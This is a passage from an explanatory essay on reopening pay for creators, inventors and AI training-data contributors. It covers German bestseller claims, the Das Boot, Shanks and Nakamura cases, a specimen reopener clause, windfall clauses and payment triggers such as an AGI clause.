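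An author needs to know the income to use this right, so Section 32d requires the contract partner to report the use of the work and the income from it once a year. If a licensee further down the chain made the money, the author claims directly from that licensee. But two exceptions to the reporting duty would hurt contributors to AI. The partner need not report to someone who made only a "secondary contribution", meaning one with little influence on the product, unless that person offers verifiable signs that they need the figures for a claim. Almost any single text among the millions in a training set would be secondary, so its author would have to find evidence before seeing any accounts. The partner also need not report if the effort would be out of proportion to the income.

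Section 32a sets no deadline, so Germany's general limitation rules apply, normally three years from the end of the year in which the claimant learned the facts. No contract can remove the claim in advance, and a firm that uses the work significantly in Germany cannot avoid it by choosing foreign law. A collective agreement can replace the claim if it expressly provides for a further share. Authors may license a work to everyone for free, as open-source programmers do, in which case there is no fee to reopen.

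### Pay for uses that nobody knew

Under section 31a, a German author may sign away rights in kinds of use that don't exist yet, but only in writing. Before starting such a use, the other party must notify the author, who then has three months to revoke the grant. The right to revoke ends if the two sides agree on pay for the new use or if the author dies. If the use goes ahead, section 32c gives the author separate fair pay, and the author doesn't have to show that the old fee was too low.

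Suppose a novelist granted a publisher all known and unknown uses in 2005, and the publisher licensed its older titles for AI training in 2026. If training was an unknown type of use in 2005, the novelist had a right to notice, and the developer that received the licence owes the novelist the separate pay. The publisher will argue that computers were already analysing text statistically in 2005. The result depends on how narrowly a court defines a type of use, and the same argument will arise over any contract that relies on the word "unknown". For contracts signed today, training is plainly a known use.

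### The European and American versions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to give authors and performers a right like Germany's. Article 20 lets them claim further pay from their contract partner, or from whoever took over its rights, if the agreed pay turns out to be "disproportionately low". The directive doesn't define that phrase, so the German courts' comparison with half the fair fee is only one way to apply it. Article 21 adds a voluntary procedure outside court, which authors' organisations may start at a member's request. Article 23 excludes people who write computer programs from these rules, so someone paid to write sample code for a model cannot rely on them.

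American law lets authors reclaim their rights rather than adjusting the price. govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the official text of the statute, includes Congress's 1976 explanation that authors bargain from a weak position, partly because nobody can determine a work's value until someone has exploited it. Section 203 therefore lets an author end a transfer or licence during a five-year window that opens 35 years after signing. For publishing contracts, the window opens 35 years after publication or 40 years after signing, whichever comes first. The author must give written notice two to ten years ahead and record it with the Copyright Office. Joint authors can end a grant only if a majority of them agree. Section 203 covers grants made from 1978 onwards, so nobody could serve a notice before 2003, as the US Copyright Office's *Termination of Transfers and Licenses Under 17 U.S.C. §203*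 explains.

Under Section 203 of the US Copyright Act, an author who licensed a text for AI training on 5 December 2026 could end the licence on 5 December 2061 at the earliest, after giving notice between December 2051 and December 2059. By then, the model trained on it would be long obsolete. The section also lets the owner of a derivative work, such as a film made from a play, keep using it under the old terms, and a developer would argue that a trained model is a derivative work. Authors Alliance's *17 U.S. Code § 203*, a proposed rewrite of the section, would end transfers automatically after five years, which suits AI much better. A drafter can get the same result now by licensing data for a short term.

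### The cameraman of Das Boot

The production company Bavaria hired Jost Vacano in 1980 as chief cameraman of the film Das Boot and paid him a total of DM 204,000 (€104,304) for his work and the rights in it. The film received six Oscar nominations, including one for his camera work, and earned money for decades from cinemas, television, video and DVD.

Vacano sued in 2008, and the first years of the case were about whether he could see the accounts. In *Das Boot* (2011), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that one co-author may bring a claim alone and demand the income figures.

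The Munich appeal court then calculated what Bavaria owed Vacano. A film-industry agreement suggested a minimum of 1.272 percent of licence income for camera work, and the court raised this to 2.25 percent because of his outstanding contribution. Bavaria had earned €8,305,920 from licences between 29 March 2002, when the law began to cover old contracts, and June 2014, so his share was €186,883. Bavaria also showed clips on its studio tour. The court credited the film with a seventh of the tour's €25.1 million in revenue and awarded him 0.5 percent of that seventh, or €17,951, bringing the total to €204,834.

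The court then spread the original fee evenly over the years and allotted €42,755 of it to the time after March 2002. That was less than half of €204,834, so Bavaria owed the difference, €162,079. The court also ordered the broadcaster WDR to pay €89,857 and the video distributor EuroVideo €186,491, for a total of €438,427 before interest and tax.

In April 2021 the BGH set these awards aside. It accepted the 2.25 percent and the use of gross revenue, but found three mistakes. The Munich judges had counted the whole fee against Bavaria, although part of it paid for rights that other companies used. They had spread the fee evenly over time, although a flat fee is used up once the income has outgrown it. They had also not properly accounted for the seven additional cameramen named in the credits, who may have a claim to part of the 2.25 percent. Bavaria put their part at 20 percent or more.

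These corrections partly cancel out. If the other cameramen deserve 20 percent, Vacano's fair pay drops to €163,867. But at the Munich court's rates, Bavaria's income before 2002 would have justified about €344,000, over three times his whole fee. His fee had therefore probably been used up by 2002, leaving nothing to deduct from his fair pay, and the award would be almost the same as before.

In Vacano's parallel case against other public broadcasters, a Stuttgart court awarded €77,334, an appeal court raised that to €315,018, and the BGH sent the case back because of calculation errors, according to Raab's *Supreme Court decides on appropriate remuneration for ‘Das Boot’ chief cameraman* (2020). British Cinematographer's *Jost Vacano BVK ASC receives additional compensation from the ARD broadcasters* (2021) reports that the broadcasters, including WDR, then settled for €160,000 plus tax,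 which also covered interest and future broadcasts. Bavaria and EuroVideo eventually settled for about €500,000. After 14 years Vacano had received more than six times his original fee, and he said it roughly covered his legal costs.

### Inventors who were employees

British employers own the inventions their staff make as part of the job. Section 40 of the Patents Act 1977 gives the inventor a fair share if a patent has been of "outstanding benefit" to the employer. Ian Shanks worked for Unilever's research company on a salary of £18,000 and a car. He built his first blood-sugar sensor at home, according to the New Law Journal. The research company sold the rights to Unilever for £100. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2019) puts Unilever's later net benefit at about £24.3 million.

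Shanks applied for compensation in June 2006. The UK Supreme Court records that the first official to decide the claim, in 2013, found that the benefit was not outstanding given the size and nature of Unilever's business. Two courts upheld that refusal. In October 2019 the Supreme Court instead compared the benefit with what the group had gained from other patents from the same company's research, and by that measure Shanks's patents stood out (*Shanks v Unilever Plc and Others*, 2019). Because the choice of comparison decided the case, a reopener that depends on "exceptional" success should say whether a dataset is to be compared with the developer's other datasets or with its total turnover.

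The court set the inventor's share at 5 percent. The National Law Review explains that inventing was part of Shanks's normal duties and that Unilever had negotiated the licences, though with little effort and no real risk. Gowling WLG, a law firm, reports that the court added inflation averaging 2.8 percent a year, which raised the award from £1.2 million (5 percent of £24 million) to £2 million. At that rate, the increase covers about 18 years of inflation.

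Shuji Nakamura's claim in Japan produced the widest range of figures. He developed the blue light-emitting diode (LED) at Nichia, a chemical company, which paid him a bonus of about $200, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. At one stage he continued the work despite written orders to stop. Japanese law then entitled employees who assigned a patent to their employer to "reasonable remuneration", which depended on the employer's profit from the invention and the employer's contribution to making it.

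Compound Semiconductor's *Nakamura awarded $189 million for LED patents* explains how the Tokyo District Court calculated the award in January 2004. The court estimated Nichia's sales from 1994 to 2010 at 1.2 trillion yen. It reasoned that if Nichia had licensed its patents, rivals would have sold about half as much, 600 billion yen, and paid royalties of at least 20 percent. The court valued the exclusive right at 120.8 billion yen and credited Nakamura with half, 60.4 billion yen. It awarded him 20 billion yen because that was the amount he had asked for.

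A year later the parties settled in the Tokyo High Court for 608 million yen plus interest, about 844 million in all, for every invention Nakamura had made at Nichia. The Intellectual Property High Court of Japan's *New trend in the employee's invention compensation* explains the drop. The High Court judges assumed a royalty of 10 or 7 percent on half of Nichia's sales. They counted very little for the years after 2002, because Nichia had by then exchanged free licences with its only two rivals. They also cut Nakamura's share from 50 to 5 percent, reasoning that an employee who bears no risk of loss should not receive an entrepreneur's return.

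| | Vacano and Bavaria, 2017 | Shanks, 2019 | Nakamura, 2004 | Nakamura, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain that counted | €8.3 million from licences, €3.6 million from tours | £24 million | ¥120.8 billion | about ¥12 billion, working back from the result |
| One person's share | 2.25% and 0.5% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Share in money | €204,834 | £1.2 million | ¥60.4 billion | ¥608 million |
| Final adjustment | less €42,755 of the old fee | inflation | limited to the claim | interest |
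| Result | €162,079, later set aside | £2 million | ¥20 billion | about ¥844 million |

The judges borrowed a percentage or used their own judgment, without measuring how much of the gain each person had caused. In Japan, 5 percent then became the usual figure. Data for AI has no customary rate, so a contract that lets a judge set the percentage later leaves most of the price undecided.

### Objections to reopening a price

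Firms object that they can't plan for such claims. Vacano's broadcasters faced awards that differed by a factor of four for the same broadcasts, and Nakamura's settlement before interest was about 3 percent of his first award. Combined claims could also exceed a product's revenue, as they would if 45 people were each entitled to 2.25 percent of it. Bavaria made a similar argument, but the BGH rejected it because the lower court had found no facts that made this likely. A reopener for AI needs a limit on total payments because a model may have millions of contributors, compared with a few dozen creators for a film. Germany's exception for collective agreements offers a way to set that limit, since a firm and a union can agree on the total in advance.

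The right also mainly helps people who can afford to sue. Vacano spent 14 years on his claim and Shanks spent 13. *Angemessene Nachvergütung für Musical-Libretto* (2025) reports a Hamburg court's October 2024 decision on a musical's libretto, in a case whose file number dates from 2014. Even Nakamura was left with only "a small amount of money" after taxes and lawyers, as he told Compound Semiconductor in *Nichia marches on Nakamura licks wounds and pays lawyers*. German law lets authors' associations seek an injunction against a firm that repeatedly fails to report income, which spreads one legal bill over many members. A contract can do more by sending disputes to an expert at the firm's expense.

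Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe that a known outcome was always likely. Judges who know that a film succeeded may also overrate the people who made it. The Munich court raised Vacano's percentage partly because of his Oscar nomination and prizes, and the Tokyo judge who credited Nakamura with half the gain called the invention world-class. Parties can reduce this risk by agreeing on the percentage at signing and letting only the income vary.

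The strongest objection is that contributors don't refund their fees when a work fails. Consider again the archive with a 1 percent chance of earning $10 million, for which the developer would pay a flat fee of $5,450, or 5 percent of its average earnings. If a court will later top up any low fee to a full 5 percent, the top-ups alone cost the developer $5,450 on average, so it has no reason to pay anything upfront, and the flat fee becomes a royalty again.

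A weaker reopener avoids most of this. Suppose the contributor receives 1 percent of whatever the archive earns above $1 million. That pays $90,000 in the best case and costs the developer $900 on average, so the developer can still offer $4,550 upfront. If both sides know the odds, the package is worth about as much to the contributor with no savings as a guaranteed $4,880, which is about $570 less than the $5,450 flat fee. But the contributor comes out ahead if the developer has run tests that put the chance of the best case at 5 percent, because the extra payment is then worth $4,500 on average.

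### A specimen reopener

The clause below applies the weaker version to a contract for training data. It ties the extra payment to the whole model's income, so nobody has to trace how much of that income came from one archive.

1. The Company pays the Contributor $4,550, which the Contributor keeps whether or not the Data prove useful.
2. Once total Income from Covered Models passes $1 billion, the Company also pays the Contributor 1 percent of all further Income, multiplied by the Contributor's Fraction. The Fraction is 0.1 percent.
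3. A Covered Model is any model that anyone trains on the Data with the Company's permission, or on the outputs of another Covered Model.
4. Income means gross revenue from Covered Models, plus a fair licence fee for any use or exchange that brings in no revenue of its own.
5. For 15 years the Company publishes total Income once a year. The Contributors' association may send an auditor, and the Company pays for the audit if its figure was more than 5 percent too low.
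6. The Company may use the Data only to train language models. It gives three months' notice of any other use, and the Contributor may refuse or agree a separate fee.
7. If the parties disagree about a sum, an independent expert decides within 90 days at the Company's expense. The association may act for the Contributor.
8. The Company may transfer the Data or a Covered Model only to someone who accepts this clause in writing.

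If the models earn $10 billion, the contributor gets 0.1 percent of 1 percent of $9 billion, or $90,000. As long as all contributors' fractions total no more than 100 percent, the company never owes more than 1 percent of its further income. An annotation contract could set the fraction by the hour. If 10 million hours of labelling shared a fraction of 10 percent, each hour would bring in an extra 90 cents when the models earned $10 billion.

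The parties would probably fight over these points:

- Training on outputs. Without item 3, the company could train a new model on the old one's answers and owe nothing. With it, the company may still be paying for the archive after five generations of models, and it will ask for the fraction to shrink with each one.
- Income from mixed products. If the model is one feature of an office suite, someone must decide how much of the subscription counts. The Munich court's seventh of the studio tour was an estimate of this kind. Item 4 also covers free exchanges of licences, because Nichia's exchange removed most of the later income from Nakamura's calculation.
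- New uses. A language model that steers a robot could count as the agreed use or as another one. A list of permitted products would be clearer than a general description, but it needs updating.
- The fraction. A contributor whose archive turns out to be vital will say that 0.1 percent is too low. If the expert may change it, the company loses the certainty that it paid for.
- Rights under statute. A German author could still bring a section 32a claim on top of these payments, and only a collective agreement with an express further share could replace it. The company will want to deduct what it has already paid.
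- Later waivers. Two parties can always amend their own contract. A company with promising test results could offer each contributor $500 to delete items 2 to 8, and many would accept. The statutes make waivers in advance void, which a private clause cannot do by itself, but the contract can at least require the association's consent to any change.

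## Windfall clauses

A windfall clause is a firm's binding promise, made in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits. It pays everyone and works on a much larger scale than a reopener, which pays named contributors when their work earns far more than expected.

The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's version, a firm keeps all its profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and everything above that goes to humanity. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea with a payment formula, an analysis of company law and replies to objections. They called it a starting point and wrote that they were not very confident firms should adopt it.

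*The Windfall Clause* warns that AI might one day do most of the work people are paid for, while the profits go to the shareholders of a few firms. Money from the clause would support people who lost their livelihoods through no fault of their own and limit the political turmoil that might follow. The paper also suggests that the terms would be easier to negotiate now, before some parties are very rich and others resentful.

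The contract is between the signatory, the firm that makes the promise, and the distributor, which receives the money and spends it for the public good. The public benefits but is not a party to the contract.

### The payment formula

O'Keefe and colleagues set six requirements for the formula:

- Transparency. Anyone can work out what the firm owes, which prevents disputes and makes the clause easier to enforce.
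- Scale-sensitivity. The payment depends on the size of the world economy, because a profit that looks enormous today may be ordinary in a much richer world.
- Adequacy. The payment is large enough to make a real difference to the problems that justify it.
- Pre-windfall commitment. The firm pays small amounts before its profits become extreme. This shows that it meant to be bound, and lets the distributor practise while little is at stake.
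- Incentive alignment. The firm always keeps more if it earns more, and its total bill never jumps suddenly.
- Competitiveness. The firm can still afford to invest as much as it needs to keep up with rivals that have not signed.

Bostrom's ceiling fails the fifth requirement, because a firm that has reached it gains nothing from earning another dollar. The 2020 formula uses brackets instead, like an income tax. It measures profit before income tax as a share of gross world product, which is the value of everything the world produces in a year. The firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world product, 1 percent of the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that. The 1 percent rate is about what a typical large American company gives to charity. The 20 percent rate is slightly below the usual corporate tax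 rate.

A firm whose profits equal 2 percent of world product owes nothing on the first 0.1 percent. It owes 1 percent of the next 0.9 percent, which is 0.009 percent of world product, and 20 percent of the last 1 percent, which is 0.2 percent of world product. The total is 0.209 percent of world product, or about a tenth of the firm's profits.

The second example is set in 2060, when world product might be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. A firm earns $5 trillion:

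1. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion.
2. It owes 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion.
3. It owes 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

The firm therefore owes $488.12 billion for the year. With Bostrom's ceiling at $1 trillion, it would owe $4 trillion.

### What firms would owe now

In 2020 Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm with profits in the second bracket. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06 percent of world product in 2018 and would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had reached the third bracket.

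Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has since reached the second bracket. It earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). At that rate, it would earn about $261 billion a year. If world product is about $120 trillion, the second bracket starts at $120 billion, and Nvidia would owe 1 percent of the $141 billion above that, or about $1.4 billion. The actual amount would be somewhat higher, because the $65.3 billion is profit after tax.

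The table applies the formula to a $120 trillion economy:

| Yearly profit | Share of world product | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | $0 | 0% |
| $261 billion | 0.22% | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $250.8 billion | 10.5% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.17 trillion | 18.1% |

Large payments start in the third bracket, when profit reaches $1.2 trillion, about 4.6 times Nvidia's current profit. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that a firm was unlikely to move quickly from the first bracket to the third, so it would have years to get used to paying. But Nvidia's revenue has doubled in a year, and if its profit doubled every year, it would reach the third bracket in a little over two years. Nvidia also shows that the largest profits from AI need not go to the companies that build the models, so a clause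 signed only by those companies could miss them.

### Why an early promise is cheap

The cost of a promise to a firm today depends on the size, likelihood and timing of the payments. Suppose that in 2019 a firm had a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards, and otherwise would owe nothing. Money due decades from now is worth much less today, because a firm could invest a smaller sum now and let it grow. O'Keefe and colleagues discounted the payments by 10 percent a year, roughly the return investors expect from an internet software company. If the payments were certain, they would cost $64.9 billion in 2019 terms, so a 1 percent chance of owing them costs $649 million. That is about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

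Their method takes 10 percent off each later year's payment. The more usual method divides by 1.1 for each year, which gives about $1.08 billion. That is still cheap for a very large company, but the price rises quickly as the windfall gets closer. If the same firm had a 10 percent chance of owing the same amount every year starting in ten years, the promise would cost about $207 billion, nearly 200 times as much, so few firms would sign if they waited until then.

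The low expected cost also helps make the promise legal. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest. Delaware courts allow reasonable donations, using the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide. A windfall payment could exceed this, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should look at the expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. Zuckerberg later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, but that doesn't show that the grant was excessive when Facebook made it. The argument seems sound, but no court has ruled on a windfall clause. Under Germany's bestseller claim, by contrast, judges use hindsight.

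A public promise may bring the firm some benefits straight away, by attracting employees and customers and making governments less likely to tax it heavily or nationalise it. Fear of nationalisation has led firms to offer money before. The mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo while the atomic bomb was being developed. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he did not want people to notice how large the profits were.

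### Could a clause make AI development safer?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether a clause would also make firms more careful. It starts from an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which firms race to build an AI powerful enough to transform society. Each firm has a capability, which measures how fast it can work, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster if the firm wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins.

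If there is a disaster, every firm gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus a number called enmity, which measures how much firms mind a rival winning. With an enmity of 0.5, losing to a rival is half as bad as a disaster.

Suppose one of two firms leads by 0.1 in capability, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other firm can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − 0.1. Winning that way is worth about s − 0.1 to the other firm, while losing is worth 0.5s, so overtaking is the better choice whenever s is above 0.2. The leader therefore can't choose more than 0.2 without being overtaken, and at that level the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

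Now suppose both firms have promised to give away half the prize if they win, and each values money given to good causes at 70 percent of money it keeps. Winning is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6. Overtaking is now worthwhile only if 0.85 × (s − 0.1) exceeds 0.6s, which requires s to be above 0.34. The leader can be more careful, and its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.29 (0.34 × 0.85), even though it gives away half the prize. If both firms promise to give away about 85 percent, the leader can choose full safety, and its payoff rises to about 0.74.

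Bova and colleagues also averaged over all possible leads. For two firms in a race of medium danger, their formula gives a 23 percent chance of disaster without a clause. If the firms promise the whole prize before either knows who is ahead, the risk falls to zero. Both firms benefit if they consider the donations less than about 0.4 times as bad as a disaster. The more dangerous the race, the more firms gain from joining. After learning who is ahead, firms usually still prefer the clause they signed to no clause. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway, because its donations would not reduce the risk. That leader may also be the firm most likely to earn a windfall.

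The model assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that a disaster harms all firms equally, and that the winner keeps its promise. Its main result also depends on firms promising a very large share of their profits. Under the 2020 formula, a firm with profits of 2 percent of world product gives away about a tenth of them, which in the example above raises the leader's safety only from 0.2 to about 0.22. The model therefore supports a much more generous clause than the one O'Keefe and colleagues described, and it would be harder to get firms to sign.

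Larks (2023) argues in a forum post, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, that a clause could even make the race worse. If a founder who runs a firm owns 10 percent of it and the clause takes half the profits, the founder's share falls from 10 percent of the profits to 5 percent, but the founder may also decide which causes receive the half that the clause takes. Someone with strong political views might prefer that, and might race harder to stop a rival from having the same power. O'Keefe and colleagues planned for a separate distributor with legal duties, but Larks expects managers to have a lot of say in how such a body is set up. Larks suggests that all firms name the same beneficiaries in advance.

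### Objections about whether it would pay

The threshold is so high that the clause may never produce much money. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they designed it for an unlikely future and that other policies should cover other outcomes. Nvidia's profits make a windfall easier to imagine than it was in 2020, but AI profits could be spread across ten firms, with none earning enough to owe much. In a $120 trillion economy, a single firm earning $10 trillion would owe about $1.77 trillion. Ten firms earning $1 trillion each would owe $88 billion between them, a twentieth as much, although the lost jobs might be the same. A formula based on the combined profits of all signatories would fix this, but each firm's payment would then depend on its rivals' profits.

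Firms might also hide their profits. *Extractive windfalls and profit shifting risks* (Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler, 2025) found that multinational mining, oil and gas companies report 18 percent of their profits in tax havens, where they do little real business. A windfall clause is better protected than a national tax because it can count the whole group's profits wherever they appear, so moving a profit from France to Bermuda would not reduce the payment. This protection requires the parent company to sign. If Isomorphic Labs signed and Alphabet did not, Alphabet could keep the most valuable products in another subsidiary. A firm could also reduce its profit by paying its owners large salaries. Unlike wasteful spending, this would benefit the owners while avoiding a 20-cent payment on each dollar.

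A firm could also avoid the clause by selling the AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price counts as profit, so the clause takes its share of that. Suppose a system is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two-thirds. The shareholders would keep $1 trillion if the firm held on to the system. To do as well from a sale, they would need a price of at least $3 trillion, and no buyer would pay more than that. This reply works once everyone knows the system's value, but a firm may sell before then. A firm that sells an unfinished system for $600 billion, and has no other profit that year, owes 1 percent of $480 billion, or $4.8 billion. The buyer may later earn trillions and owe nothing. The specimen reopener prevents this by allowing transfers only to buyers who accept its terms, and a windfall clause needs the same rule.

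### Objections about who would sign

A firm that expects to win has the most to lose by signing. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that such a firm could not expect to keep everything. If one company earned trillions while millions of people lost their jobs, governments would probably tax it heavily or take it over. The clause might cost the firm no more than that, and the firm would get the credit for it. This is a fair reply for a firm that takes the threat of taxes seriously, but a firm with enough influence to prevent them has less reason to sign, and it may be the firm with the best prospects.

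Directors' duties to shareholders also make a company less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall rises, so a signature is weak evidence that the company does not expect to pay. A similar problem left the developer in the archive example with only worthless archives to buy.

Investors may prefer firms that have not signed a windfall clause. If half of a company's value comes from futures in which the clause takes a tenth of its profits, the company is worth about 5 percent less to investors, and it must give up a slightly larger stake to raise the same money. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this a serious concern. They suggest that the firm could pay in shares, and that new investors could receive a class of shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. The existing owners would then bear the whole cost of the clause. If the firm sold enough of these protected shares, the clause would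 cover very little of its profit.

A large payment could also discourage investment. Suppose a new data centre would earn 15 percent a year, and investors want at least 10 percent. After the 21 percent American federal tax on profits, about 11.9 percent is left, so the firm builds it. If the firm also owes 20 percent under the clause and cannot deduct the payment from its taxes, it keeps about 8.9 percent and does not build. In the top bracket it keeps about 4.4 percent. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that firms have little reason to think about such unlikely profits today, and that a company earning that much can still invest huge sums. They add that sharing the gains would then matter more than speeding up innovation. Their first argument applies only to decisions made before the profits arrive.

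Taxes could make the problem worse. Larks points out that the clause counts profit before tax, so a 50 percent payment and a tax of more than 50 percent would together exceed the firm's profit. Counting profit after tax would prevent this. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest instead that an independent body could let a fair global tax replace the clause. They accept that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and that governments are better at collecting them. Their main argument for a private promise is that a national tax mostly helps the citizens of the country that collects it, while money from the clause can go to people in countries with no AI industry.

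### Why contributors get no special share

A windfall clause fits the argument that the knowledge behind AI belongs to everyone, but it poorly suits someone who wants to be paid for a particular contribution. If the distributor shared the $488 billion equally among 10 billion people, each person would get about $49, including a crystallographer who had deposited 50 structures in the Protein Data Bank.

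The distributor might not pay cash at all. O'Keefe and colleagues mention evidence that malaria prevention and deworming do more good per dollar than cash grants. They want the distributor to spend the money effectively, account for it, give people a voice in the decisions and keep the firm's support. These aims can conflict, and none gives priority to people whose work trained the models.

American cities have used windfall clauses that pay the contributor. When a city helps pay for a private sports stadium, the contract sometimes gives the public a share if the owner later sells the team for a very high price. An AI firm could do the same for its contributors by reserving part of the windfall payment for them. Five percent of $488 billion is about $24 billion, or $244 each for 100 million contributors. This would also be easier to justify to shareholders, because a payment agreed in return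 for data is a business cost and not a gift.

Contributors who can negotiate should ask for their own term rather than rely on a general clause. Under a general clause, only the distributor has a contract with the firm, so a contributor might have no right to sue if the firm does not pay. The specimen reopener also has a much lower threshold. It starts paying when a company's models have earned $1 billion in total, while under the 2020 formula a firm in a $120 trillion economy owes nothing until it makes $120 billion of profit in one year.

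### What has happened since 2020

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. In 2023 Larks knew of no firm that had backed such a promise with a legally binding trust. In the forum post *The Intelligence Dividend*, Jason proposes a version that would start paying now and writes that the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf".

*The Windfall Trust*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity. Firms that had signed a windfall clause would pay into the fund, which would pay out an income, starting with the poorest people, until everyone in the world had a basic minimum. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate non-profit.

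The new organisation has put more of its effort into advising governments. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents policy proposals on job losses, education, safety nets and ways to share the gains from AI. The trust's chief executive, Adrian Brown, works on labour markets, income protection and public finances, according to Bloomberg CityLab's *Adrian Brown*. In 2026 Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* discussed two American plans for public stakes in AI companies and noted that both raise questions about inequality between countries. A fund for all of humanity was meant to avoid that problem.

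In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning argue that waiting for a windfall is a mistake, because by the time a payment falls due, the firms that owe it may be powerful enough to avoid it. They would rather spread skills, computing power and ownership before the windfall arrives. Their argument challenges the main attraction of the clause. A promise is easiest to make when payment is far away, but the delay also gives the firm more time to become too powerful to be held to it.

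The closest thing to a windfall clause at an AI company is a gift of shares. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund inside the company, if its stockholders approved. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, report that OpenAI has also been outlining ways to share its wealth. They add that neither company has settled how its plans will work, how open they will be or who will choose the beneficiaries. Anthropic's fund might pay "specific populations", which could in principle include contributors. As a smaller precedent, Google promised its foundation about 1 percent of its equity and profits in 2004 and followed through a year later.

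A gift of shares has value long before a windfall. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, so 5 percent would be worth about $50 billion. Under the 2020 formula, by contrast, the company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $120 billion. If the fund kept its 5 percent and received a matching share of profits, it would receive more than it would under the clause until profits reached about $1.5 trillion a year. Above that, the clause would pay more. At $5 trillion, it would pay about $771 billion, compared with $250 billion from the shares.

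Anthropic's founders have also pledged 80 percent of their wealth, and the company matches employees' donations at up to three to one. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, puts the founders' pledge at $112 billion and points out that the value of all this giving depends on the company's share price. If the shares lost half their value, the pledge would fall to $56 billion. The founders could also change their minds, as the article's title suggests.

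## Choosing the trigger and keeping the promise

Anyone who promises to pay later has to choose a trigger, the event that makes the payment due, and a base, the quantity the payee receives a share of. The windfall formula uses yearly profit as both, and the specimen reopener uses the total revenue of the trained models. A share price, a calendar date or an ability of the AI system can also be used. The choice determines who can check the payment, who can avoid it and how long the payee waits.

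Even with a good trigger, the payer may want to back out once the sum becomes large. OpenAI took on two such commitments in 2019. One made Microsoft's rights depend on what OpenAI's systems could do, and the other limited what investors could earn. Neither was still in force at the end of April 2026.

### Profit, revenue, share price, a date or a capability

| Trigger or base | Who can measure it | Who can manipulate it | When it pays |
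|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | The company's accountants and auditors | The company, by spending more or moving income to an affiliate | Late, and perhaps never if the company keeps expanding |
| Revenue | The same people, with less room for judgment | The company, by bundling products or bartering | From the first sale, even at a loss |
| Share price | Anyone, if the shares trade on an exchange; otherwise the company and its latest investors | The company, through share splits, payouts to owners and the timing of news | When investors expect profits, often years early |
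| A date | Anyone | Nobody | On the day, whatever the company has earned |
| A capability | Whoever runs the tests, usually the developer | The developer, by choosing the tests or delaying an announcement | At the breakthrough, which may come long before the income |

The Deep Dive (2026) reports OpenAI's leaked, audited accounts for 2025. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion. A contributor with 1 percent of revenue would have received about $131 million that year, while one with 1 percent of profit would have received nothing. OpenAI's net loss was larger, at $38.5 billion, because the accounts also included charges from its restructuring, among them a $41.55 billion swing in the value of convertible interests and a warrant liability. These charges did not come from sales, so a contract that pays a share of profit should define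 profit.

Tying payment to the share price lets the contributor benefit before profits arrive, but the price doesn't always rise with the company's value. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $5 billion each and sells 100 new ones at the same price. The company's value doubles to $1 trillion but its share price doesn't move, so a contributor who is paid when the price reaches a higher target gets nothing. If the company then splits each share in two, the price halves, and the contributor is further from the target unless the contract adjusts for splits.

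A date can't measure success at all, so it works best alongside another base, as in 1 percent of revenue for ten years.

A capability is a tempting trigger for payment because a new ability often gives a contribution its value. Two companies with strong legal teams have tried using one.

### The AGI clause

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that can do most of what people can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI (Fortune, 2019). OpenAI excluded AGI from the deal because its mission was to make AGI benefit everyone.

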